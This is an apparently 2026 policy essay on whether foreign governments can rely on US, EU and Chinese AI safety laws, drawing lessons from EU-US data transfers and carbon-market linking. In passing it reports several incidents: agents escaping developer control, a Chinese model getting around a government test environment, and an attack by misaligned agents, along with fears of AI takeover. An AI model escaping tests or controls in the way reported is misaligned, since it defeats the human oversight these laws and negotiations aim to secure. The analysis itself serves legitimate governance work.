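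This confidence comes from the Party's interests and hardly at all from the legal procedure. It would not extend to a rule that made a Chinese laboratory hold back a powerful model in a close race with the United States, because the leadership would have a strong motive to suspend the rule, and no court, opposition party or provincial government could make it hesitate.

### The cost and visibility of reversal

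| | Who can formally reverse it | A recent change | What outsiders can see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state law | The state's legislature and governor, Congress and the president, or a court | Colorado replaced its AI law 13 days after legislators introduced the new bill | Bills, votes and court filings |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, Parliament and Council together | The high-risk delay took eight months from proposal to law | The proposal, the votes and much of the argument |
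| Chinese mandatory standard | The responsible ministry, the Standardization Administration and the State Council | None yet for AI | Usually a draft, but little of the internal argument |
| CAC regulation | The CAC and its partner ministries | The CAC loosened its generative AI rules within three months of the first draft | Usually a draft, but little of the internal argument |

The AI Act is the hardest of these laws to reverse, because its supporters get several chances to object and the bargaining takes months. Anyone following Brussels had eight months' notice of the high-risk delay, long enough for a foreign government to adjust its plans. An American state law can lose force much faster, and the state's legislature may have no say. But a foreign government would at least know about the lawsuit or bill in advance, and could judge from the votes whether the new policy was likely to last.

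A Chinese reversal would hurt the leadership less at home. It might do more damage abroad if Beijing had promoted the rule to other governments, as it has promoted its companies' safety pledges. Outsiders could read the new text, but they might have little warning and would struggle to tell whether officials were correcting a technical mistake or abandoning the policy.

In all three places, the easiest way to reverse a law is to stop enforcing it. Colorado's attorney general announced the decision not to enforce. But the AI Office could prolong its technical dialogues with companies, the CAC could accept less thorough safety assessments, and a state attorney general could decline to open a case, all without announcing it.

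## Earlier cases in which foreign governments relied on domestic law

Governments have relied on each other's domestic laws before, even though they couldn't enforce those laws or prevent their repeal. Since 2000, the EU has let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States because American companies make privacy promises that a US agency can enforce. Since 2014, Quebec has let polluters comply with its climate law with permits from California. Both arrangements have had serious setbacks, which help show what a government needs before it can rely on another country's AI safety law.

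### How the EU relies on American privacy promises

EU law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries so that companies can't avoid European privacy rules by processing the data elsewhere. The restriction mostly stops applying to a country if the European Commission finds, in an "adequacy decision", that the country protects data about as well as the EU does.

For the United States, the Commission has based its adequacy decisions on a scheme that companies join one by one. The scheme has had three versions: Safe Harbor (2000), Privacy Shield (2016) and the Data Privacy Framework (2023). All three work in roughly the same way:

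1. The US Department of Commerce issues a set of privacy principles.
2. An American company publicly certifies that it follows them. Nobody has to join, but the principles bind a company that does.
3. If the company breaks its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can pursue it for deceiving the public.
4. The European Commission treats certified companies as providing adequate protection, so European firms can send them data without further permission.

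Under Safe Harbor, the FTC also promised to give priority to complaints from EU member states. Few complaints reach the FTC today. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that a complaint goes first to the company, then to an independent dispute body and then to binding arbitration. More than 3,700 organisations took part in the Data Privacy Framework in November 2026.

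Like SB 53, California's AI safety law, the scheme lets the government punish a company for breaking its own published promise. But a company that certifies must accept the scheme's principles as written. Birch, the imaginary AI developer that promised only to "consider" safeguards, couldn't have joined by promising only to consider protecting people's data.

Although Safe Harbor's principles were fixed, the Commission found in 2013 that a significant number of the 3,246 certified companies did not fully comply with the scheme. It concluded that Safe Harbor couldn't continue as it was, but that revoking it would harm member companies on both sides of the Atlantic, so it opened talks with Washington instead. The Commission could withdraw the benefit at any time, but the harm this would do to European businesses made the threat less convincing.

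### Why the first two arrangements fell

A private citizen's complaint led to the end of Safe Harbor. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance, an Austrian Facebook user named Max Schrems asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused, partly because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid in *Schrems* (2015).

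The problem was that the privacy principles bound companies but not the US government. A certified company had to disregard the principles whenever they conflicted with American national security requirements. The Commission had not identified any US rules that limited this interference with Europeans' privacy, or any effective legal remedy for it. The court said it didn't need to examine the content of the principles, so the companies' poor compliance wasn't what ended the scheme.

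In the same judgment, the CJEU accepted in principle that a government may rely on self-certification by another country's companies, but held that the reliability of such certification depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations in practice. The Commission must also check periodically that its finding is still justified, and again whenever new evidence raises doubts.

To address the surveillance problem, the Privacy Shield added an ombudsperson in the US government to handle complaints from Europeans. The Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in July 2020, in Schrems's second case. The court explained in a press release, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not guaranteed to be independent and had no power to bind the intelligence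 agencies.

Although the ruling ended the EU's main arrangement, data transfers continued because the court left a second legal route open. Companies could still use standard contracts approved by the Commission, provided they checked that the recipient could honour them and stopped the transfer if it couldn't.

The Schrems cases suggest that, even under an AI safety law, a company could keep every promise while its government does what worries other countries. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Suppose the Pentagon asked Alder, the imaginary developer that promised a filter on biological weapons requests, for a version without the filter for a lawful classified project. California would probably have no case against Alder, yet the Chinese government might care more about that project than about anything Alder sells to the public.

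### The present framework and the power to fire its enforcers

The Biden administration answered the second judgment with an executive order in October 2022 and a Justice Department regulation. They limited surveillance and created the Data Protection Review Court, an executive-branch body that hears complaints from Europeans and can bind the intelligence agencies. The Commission then adopted its third adequacy decision in July 2023.

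Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the CJEU, to annul that decision. The court refused in September 2025. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, reports in *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025) that the court confirmed American protection was adequate on the date the Commission adopted its decision.

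The choice of date mattered because, by 2025, President Trump had removed several members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which helps choose the review court's judges. eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* notes that the General Court had counted this board among the layers of oversight that made American protection adequate. Allioui (2025) objects in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that the removals had stopped the board from functioning, and that the CJEU has previously taken later events into account. The removals were still before the American courts in November 2026, according to James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026).

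Latombe appealed to the CJEU on four grounds, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). Two concern the review court: the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges, and whether the executive can create a proper tribunal without a statute. The third concerns bulk collection of data without prior authorisation. The fourth is that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk, which makes it hard for a foreign government to rely on that list as a limit.

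The appeal was still pending in November 2026. It may fail without a ruling on these points. The law professor Théodore Christakis told the Cross-Border Data Forum that Latombe probably has no right to sue, because he is in the same position as millions of other users.

A different threat came from the US Supreme Court, which held in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president can fire FTC commissioners at will. Until then, a president needed a reason such as neglect of duty. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the EU had lost the independent enforcer its treaties require, and that the Commission had relied on the FTC 259 times in its decision. In a letter, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection regulators, asked the Commission to assess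 the ruling's effects.

According to Duball, officials on both sides told an industry conference in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework. The American official said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. That is true, but the main worry is that a president can now fire commissioners who enforce a promise against a favoured company. Schrems was preparing a third challenge on this basis.

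The review court may be safer than the FTC. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the Supreme Court took away Congress's power to protect officials like the FTC's commissioners from dismissal, whereas the executive's own regulation protects the review court's judges. Under older rulings that the Supreme Court left in place, the executive must obey this regulation while it is in force, and can repeal it only through a public procedure in which it gives reasons. The EU's adequacy decision also depends on the regulation staying in force.

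The three lawyers have a stake in this argument, since they defended this kind of design as early as 2022. noyb replies that the president can change the executive order underlying the review court at any time. Both can be right, because an executive order is much easier to withdraw than a regulation.

AI laws could borrow two features of this design that make an institution's self-imposed rule more dependable. Changing the rule is slow and public, and the other side's concession ends if the rule is dropped. SB 53 has neither feature. A company can weaken its own framework and wait up to 30 days to explain the change.

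*Slaughter* also means that Congress probably can't stop the president from firing the leaders of a powerful AI regulator. This strengthens the case for letting state attorneys general help enforce a federal AI law, since the president can't fire them.

### How California and Quebec share a carbon market

California and Quebec both run cap-and-trade systems. Each government sets a falling limit on total greenhouse gas emissions from large polluters and issues a matching number of one-tonne allowances. Companies buy allowances at auction or from one another and must hand over enough to cover their emissions.

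California and Quebec linked their emissions trading systems in January 2014, and each has since accepted the other's allowances as if they were its own. A cement maker in Quebec that is 1,000 allowances short, for example, can meet its obligation by buying 1,000 allowances issued by California and handing them to Quebec. Quebec's total emissions may then exceed its cap by 1,000 tonnes, but a Californian company has 1,000 fewer allowances to use, so combined emissions stay under the combined cap.

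This works only if California enforces its law. If California issued too many allowances or ignored companies that handed over too few, Quebec's climate policy would weaken without any decision by Quebec. The risk to Quebec is large because California's cap was about six times the size of Quebec's in 2015.

Several things made the risk acceptable. Both governments use the same unit, a tonne of emissions, and require independent verification of what companies report. They hold joint auctions and use a shared electronic registry, so each can see where allowances go. Penalties also grow with the breach, since a Californian company that misses the deadline has to hand over four allowances for each one it was short. SB 53, by contrast, caps the penalty at $1 million however serious the violation.

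Before California can link its emissions trading system with another, its governor must find that the other system is at least as strict and that its rules are just as enforceable. This finding is similar to an adequacy decision, except that California and Quebec each had to be satisfied with the other's system. Each side's own regulations give the link its legal force, and the agreement between the two governments mostly commits them to consult each other and keep their rules compatible.

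### The federal lawsuit and the limits on state diplomacy

The first Trump administration sued California in October 2019, arguing that the state was conducting its own foreign policy. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Congress had never approved California's agreement with Quebec.

A federal court in Sacramento ruled for California twice in 2020 in *United States v. California*. In March, the judge ruled that the state's carbon-market agreement with Quebec was neither a treaty nor the kind of compact that needs Congress's consent. Since 1893, the Supreme Court has applied the compact rule only to agreements that increase the states' political power at the expense of the federal government. California and Quebec each kept control of their own programme and could leave the agreement,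 which helped California's case.

In July, the judge also rejected the claim that the carbon market intruded on the president's power over foreign affairs. The government had not shown that the market clearly conflicted with an express foreign policy or had more than an incidental effect on foreign relations. The Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021, so no higher court has ruled on the question.

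Under the ruling, an agreement between a US state and a foreign partner is safest from constitutional challenge if the state can easily abandon it, but this also makes the agreement less reliable for the partner.

The Supreme Court can also strike down a state law that interferes with federal diplomacy, even when there is no agreement with another country. In 2000, it struck down a Massachusetts law against state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because Congress had set its own sanctions policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The president had made agreements with Germany and other countries to settle such claims by negotiation, and five of the nine justices thought California's law undermined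 those agreements.

The *Garamendi* case is a worrying precedent for SB 53, which is also a Californian disclosure law for an industry with important foreign interests. The resemblance is limited because SB 53 isn't aimed at a foreign country. But if a president agreed with Beijing on what AI developers should disclose, the Justice Department could argue that California's different rules undermined the deal. If that argument succeeded, a foreign government could lose the protection of the state law because of its own agreement with Washington.

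The federal government continued to oppose California's carbon market after losing in court. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state climate laws and singled out California's system. Five months later, California extended the market to 2045.

### Ontario's exit

Ontario, one of the partners, left the shared market in 2018. It had joined that January, and its companies took part in joint auctions in February and May. In June, voters elected a government led by Doug Ford, who had campaigned against the system. Ford announced on 15 June that Ontario would leave, and on 3 July the province revoked its regulation and banned companies from trading their allowances.

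Under the agreement, a departing member was supposed to try to give 12 months' notice. Less than three weeks passed between Ontario's announcement and the revocation, and California and Quebec had no way to make Ontario stay.

California and Quebec could still protect themselves, and on the day of Ford's announcement they blocked transfers between Ontario's accounts and their own. By then, a net total of about 13 million Ontario allowances had moved to companies in California and Quebec, and these were no longer backed by a cap. California and Quebec kept honouring them and agreed to retire a similar number of their own allowances to keep total emissions within the original limits. At the price of the last joint auction, this would have cost them roughly $190 million. The August auction went ahead without Ontario, and the price rose slightly.

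Companies that had trusted Ontario did worse. The province had sold nearly C$3 billion of allowances, and its cancellation law offered limited compensation and barred most lawsuits against the government. An American company in the Koch group had spent about $30 million in the May auction. It took Canada to international arbitration and lost in 2024 because the tribunal held that the allowances were not property under Ontario law.

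Ontario's carbon market was linked with California's and Quebec's for only about six months before Ontario left. California and Quebec recovered because they noticed the exit immediately, could stop trading with Ontario and could make up the excess emissions afterwards. The exit therefore doesn't show that linking was a mistake.

### Which conditions AI safety laws meet

The two cases have several conditions in common, which AI safety laws meet only in part:

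| Condition | Data transfers | Carbon market | AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules a company can't rewrite | Yes | Yes | EU duties and Chinese standards, but not frameworks under US state laws |
| A named enforcer | The FTC | Each government, for its own companies | Yes, but with no duty to foreign governments |
| Review by the government that relies on the law | Regular checks by the European Commission | Checks before linking, then consultation | None |
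| A benefit that government can withdraw | Free transfer of data | Recognition of allowances | Access to the EU market, but little between the US and China |
| A way to recover from failure | Standard contracts | Retiring extra allowances | None for the worst harms |

Naming an enforcer is the easiest condition to meet. California's attorney general, the EU's AI Office and China's CAC all have clear responsibilities. The FTC promised to give European complaints priority, but SB 53 gives foreign regulators no special way to report that a company seems to have broken its framework. California could create one without signing an agreement, by publishing a policy on how it handles such reports.

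A bigger gap is that no government has a duty to examine whether another country's AI law still works and publish the answer, although the AI laws provide for some review of their own definitions and rules. The data cases suggest that such a duty matters only if someone can force the reviewer to be honest. The Commission knew about Safe Harbor's faults for two years and kept the scheme going. It ended when Schrems challenged it and an independent court struck it down. No AI law gives outsiders a comparable way to challenge a government's trust in a foreign regulator.

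We can learn little from either case about relying on Chinese law. The EU, the United States, Canada and their states and provinces all have independent courts, opposition parties and a free press, so outsiders heard about failures from many sources. An American official who relied on a Chinese AI standard would have far fewer sources.

### Why failure would cost more with AI

The largest difference is that a breach of AI safety rules may be irreversible. If an American company misuses a European's data, the EU can stop further transfers. If Ontario leaves a carbon market, its partners can retire allowances. But if someone steals the weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons, or a company loses control of a very capable model, no regulator can undo the damage by withdrawing a privilege.

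A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a government gains *v* for each year it relies on another country's restraint, loses *L* if the restraint fails, and puts the chance of failure in a given year at *h*. Relying is worthwhile if

*h* < *v* / (*v* + *L*).

If a failure would do ten times as much harm as a year of the arrangement does good, the government can accept a chance of failure of up to about 9% a year. If it would do a thousand times as much, the limit is about 0.1%. The EU's data arrangements with the United States failed in court twice in 20 years, a rate of about 10% a year. That record is tolerable when a failure does little harm, but an AI agreement with the same record might be worse than no agreement.

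This calculation leaves out the danger of refusing to rely on the other country's law. If distrust leads both countries to race, each may become more likely to suffer the disaster it fears. A government should compare that danger with the danger of relying on an imperfect law, and may reasonably accept a chance of failure well above 0.1%.

The United States and China are also competing for a lead in frontier AI, whereas the parties in both older cases were mainly trying to make business easier. Ontario gained no lasting power over California by leaving the market, but a country that secretly kept developing a dangerous model while its rival waited might gain a permanent military or economic advantage. The United States and China therefore have more reason to cheat and to suspect each other of cheating.

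The US and China also have little to withdraw from each other. The leading American companies don't officially offer their models in China. Chinese developers publish many of theirs for anyone to download, and a government can't take back copies already downloaded. The US could in principle offer China better access to advanced chips in return for verified safety rules, and end that access after a breach. But China would keep the chips it had already received, and the US restricts chip exports partly because it fears what China would build with them.

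A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in Quebec as in California, but developers have no common unit of AI risk. Two companies can both call a risk "acceptable" and mean very different things, so a regulator that wanted to accept compliance with a foreign law in place of its own would have to compare judgements about what is acceptable. Governments could start with narrower things that are easier to compare, such as whether a company ran a specified test or reported an incident on time. For example, the AI Office could accept an Illinois audit as evidence that a company followed its own procedures, and still decide for itself whether those procedures were good enough.

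## What foreign governments can see, and how they have responded

Governments have no shared record for AI safety like the registry where Quebec can follow California's carbon allowances. An official in Beijing or London who wants to know whether an American company is keeping its promises has to start with what the company publishes.

### What outsiders can read

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by Public.law, anyone can read a large developer's safety framework and its report on each new frontier model. The company can redact both where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years. California's attorney general could presumably subpoena that text,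 but a foreign official couldn't. The national security exception exists largely to keep information from rival governments.

SB 53 exempts the most revealing documents from California's public records law: incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports. State officials may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the Act doesn't mention foreign governments. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report with combined incident figures that don't identify the companies involved.

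There are good reasons for this secrecy. A company will probably admit more if its rivals can't read the report, and an exact account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape. But secrecy also means that a foreign government can't read the documents that would be most useful for understanding a company's failures.

In the EU, the AI Office sees far more than the public does. The Code of Practice asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they don't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under an agreement that protects it. Britain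 or Canada could plausibly negotiate one, but the EU seems unlikely to send China a confidential report on an American model.

The CAC publishes lists of the generative AI services that have completed its filing process. It doesn't publish the security assessments, so a foreign reader learns that a service passed, but not how well it did or which questions it got wrong.

| | What anyone can read | What only officials see |
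|---|---|---|
| California | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks, whistleblowers' reports |
| EU | Some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Full frameworks and model reports, incident reports, answers to the AI Office |
| China | Standards, and the names of registered services | Security assessments and test results |

Outsiders have other sources, which have often been better. The public learned from California's lawsuit, not from a report under SB 53, that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

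Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so the models themselves may be a foreign government's best source of information about those companies. A government can download such a model and test it without asking anyone. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). British officials could not have learned this from the CAC's list. But a government can't use a downloaded model to learn about the systems a company hasn't released, or how carefully the company treats them.

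Chinese companies have also begun to publish more. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. Since then, Tencent has released an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that includes independent tests for frontier risks, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Chinese law required neither, so either company could stop next year.

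The US government has moved in the opposite direction. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order from June 2026 that created classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Companies can choose to give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and the threshold for including a model is secret. Officials also reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to pause publishing its evaluations. As a result, the US government may learn much more about American models while the Chinese government learns less.

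### Whether a foreign government can complain or sue

A foreign government that suspects a breach of SB 53 can send its evidence to California's attorney general, as anyone can. The Office of Emergency Services also accepts incident reports from members of the public, though it doesn't have to review them. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under the law, and nobody has to tell the foreign government what happened to its complaint.

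Foreign governments can sue in American courts. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that India and other countries could sue American drug companies for damages under US antitrust law. But a government needs a law that gives it a claim, and SB 53 doesn't provide one. If a model's failure damaged a foreign government's property, that government might be able to sue for negligence. This would do little to prevent a disaster, though, and prevention is the main purpose of a framework's promises.

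Individuals and businesses can use the EU's complaint channels, but the AI Act gives foreign governments no equivalent right to complain. Foreign governments can sometimes sue in the EU's courts. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions that affected it directly. But the Commission's failure to fine an American developer probably wouldn't affect China directly enough for it to sue.

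China's Interim Measures allow users of a generative AI service to complain to regulators. In practice, a foreign government would have to raise its concern through diplomats, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could ignore it.

### What the laws leave out

Even with perfect access to these documents, a rival state would miss much of what it worries about. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company with the biological weapons filter, built a special model for the Pentagon under a contract that forbade disclosing the model's abilities. Alder could argue that it didn't have to publish any report on the model.

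The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. It also mostly exempts models that haven't reached the market. China's Interim Measures cover only services for the public, and its Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission.

These gaps are understandable, since California has no power to regulate the Pentagon and EU member states have always kept national security for themselves. But they matter abroad. On 13 September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. SB 53 might help a little if Chen was thinking of criminals who misuse a model, but it does nothing to protect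 China from American intelligence agencies.

### How much a law should change a foreign estimate

A rough calculation shows how these limits combine. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will hold back a dangerous model without any law. The law can help only in the other half of cases, and only if four things are true:

- it covers what the company does (probability 0.6)
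- someone finds the breach (0.5)
- the penalty is enough to deter the company (0.4)
- the law survives long enough to matter (0.8).

The chance that the company holds back is then

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.55.

So the law raises the estimate from 50% to about 55%. Doubling the deterrent, from 0.4 to 0.8, would raise it to about 60%. Even a penalty that always deterred would give only 62%, because the company might still escape through one of the other three gaps. Raising all four numbers to 0.9 would give about 83%. A legislature that wants to impress a foreign government should therefore strengthen the weakest parts of its law together, not just raise the fine.

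All of these numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the four conditions are independent. They probably aren't, because a government that is keen to enforce the law will be better at finding breaches, punish them more severely and defend the law in court. The same inputs could give anything from 50%, if the four conditions never all held at once and the law added nothing, to 70%, if they held or failed together as much as possible.

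The foreign government also has to estimate the numbers from outside, so secret enforcement can restrain a company without reassuring anyone abroad. If Californian officials would catch half of all breaches, but Beijing thinks they would catch a quarter, the law moves Beijing's estimate only to about 52%.

Passing a law may also signal intent, which changes a foreign government's estimate of how likely the company was to behave well anyway. If the government concludes from the law that this likelihood was 60%, the total rises to about 64%, a larger increase than the state would get by doubling the deterrent. But a foreign government that read how California dropped audits from its bill and cut the maximum fine might conclude that the industry was less willing to accept limits than it had thought.

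### Amodei's proposal and Beijing's answer

Governments discussed restraint for much of 2026 but rarely referred to existing laws. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, came out in July, six months after SB 53 took effect. It said the world lacked tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

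In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. Companies would keep training models under the plan, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. It had three steps:

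1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with governments' help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

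Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei calls this step the key to making any promise about pace verifiable and compares it to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. An evaluator inside a company could see much of what outsiders cannot see under SB 53, such as the risks of a model that only employees use. A foreign government would still have to trust the evaluator, and Anthropic's choice of an American research group might not satisfy Beijing.

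China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes analyst Lian Jye Su as saying that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies had designed, since Beijing regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty. It also notes that Amodei wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible and still supported export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic had argued elsewhere that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI.

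A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to slow down and stay behind. On that reading, annual audits and ruinous fines in SB 53 would have given Beijing better evidence that Anthropic would slow down, but still no reason to accept staying behind.

Beijing rejected the plan but not all the concerns behind it. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume, and pointed to the new Framework 3.0. The two sides disagree more about who should be allowed to inspect a company than about the danger. The Straits Times reported that China had not proposed embedded monitors, although its standards allow companies to commission outside safety assessments.

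### From the September dialogue to the talks in Shenzhen

Plans for official talks predated Amodei's essay. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, after two years without one. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the two sides' trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject, and the talks were likely to lean towards export controls and model governance.

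Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more definite plans. Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026) that the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House used almost the same words, except that it wrote "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

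Neither government explained what would count as an incident. It was also unclear what kinds of notice the two sides would give each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The negotiators could have borrowed a definition from the laws in California or the EU, which both define reportable incidents and set deadlines, but they don't appear to have done so.

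A few days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, because the accord encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. To foreign governments, the fact that the accord was voluntary probably mattered more than what it covered. Within a week of agreeing to talk to China about AI risks, the president had relied on companies' promises when he could have asked Congress to make them binding.

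The November talks took place in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's official account had one line on AI safety, which called for the two countries to communicate more, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without saying what they were. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." Thorbecke called this limit the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation, and according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included it.

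The leaders' most specific reported agreement was on military AI, which the domestic laws leave out. This makes sense because each government controls its own armed forces and can speak for them, but the agreement gives companies and regulators no role.

Britain has tried a wider approach. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The American and European laws also try to provide disclosure and independent checks, so they could become a way to carry out the compact.

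In December, however, Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. This order is defensible, since a small country's law may achieve little alone. But if every government waits for an international agreement, none will pass the first law. Britain has also given up the chance to set an example, and will be asking others to accept limits that it hasn't yet imposed on its own companies.

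### Whether anyone relies on these laws

No foreign government appears to have publicly based its own restraint on SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's Code of Practice or a Chinese AI standard. Neither the agreed wording on the September dialogue nor the accounts of what the leaders said in Shenzhen mention any of them.

Chinese experts write about American policy in some detail, but they focus on the federal government. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University lists signs that both governments take AI safety more seriously. For the United States, she cites Trump's June executive order and a presidential memorandum. She doesn't mention the EU's Code or the state laws, although the state laws are binding and the order's testing scheme is voluntary. For China, she cites Xi's July speech at a Shanghai conference rather than a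 standard. Her proposals include common testing methods, incident reporting and contact points between agencies, all of which would depend on the two governments.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closer to addressing domestic law, and is wary of it. Writing in May, she favoured a mutual exchange on incident reporting and methods for testing models, but said China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US." A Californian statute is such a framework, however strict it is, so Cai would presumably see it as useful information about American companies but not as a standard for Chinese ones.

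American experts don't appear to rely on Chinese law either. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI standards closely, says Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks is nowhere near the level of American companies'. He thinks regulation may be part of the reason, because Chinese companies have so many official duties that they add little voluntary testing, whereas American companies had few and put their effort into voluntary tests. He has very low expectations of a bargain in which each country holds back because the other does.

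American proposals for the US-China dialogue mostly start with other issues. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* raises questions about open-source models, export controls, China's access to American models and who should attend. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other.

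The absence of public reliance on these laws isn't conclusive, because officials may discuss them privately and an intelligence agency could study a company's framework without announcing it. The laws are also new. California's has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on frontier models only since August. Still, neither government mentioned the laws in September, when their search for areas of agreement gave them an obvious occasion to do so.

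### The case for building on domestic law

The best argument for codification is that the US and Chinese governments each need to know when something has gone wrong in their own country for the incident channel they agreed to set up to be useful. This argument doesn't require China to trust California. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and the White House heard about Astra's delay because OpenAI chose to tell it. A government that relies on companies to volunteer such information can't promise much to a foreign government.

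Domestic reporting laws could supply that information. California can already pass incident reports to federal officials, who could use them to warn China. China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities within hours. The United States and China could agree on a short list of events to report through the channel without having to agree on how much risk is acceptable. The list could include, for example, a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks systems abroad. Each country could then write the list into its own law.

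Law might also improve the restraint itself, especially in China. If Sheehan is right that Chinese companies concentrate on what regulators require, a mandatory test for biological or hacking abilities could change their behaviour faster than another voluntary pledge. Chinese leaders already discuss AI safety as a matter for law and regulation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi calling for "laws and regulations", monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, but this one comes from a major speech.

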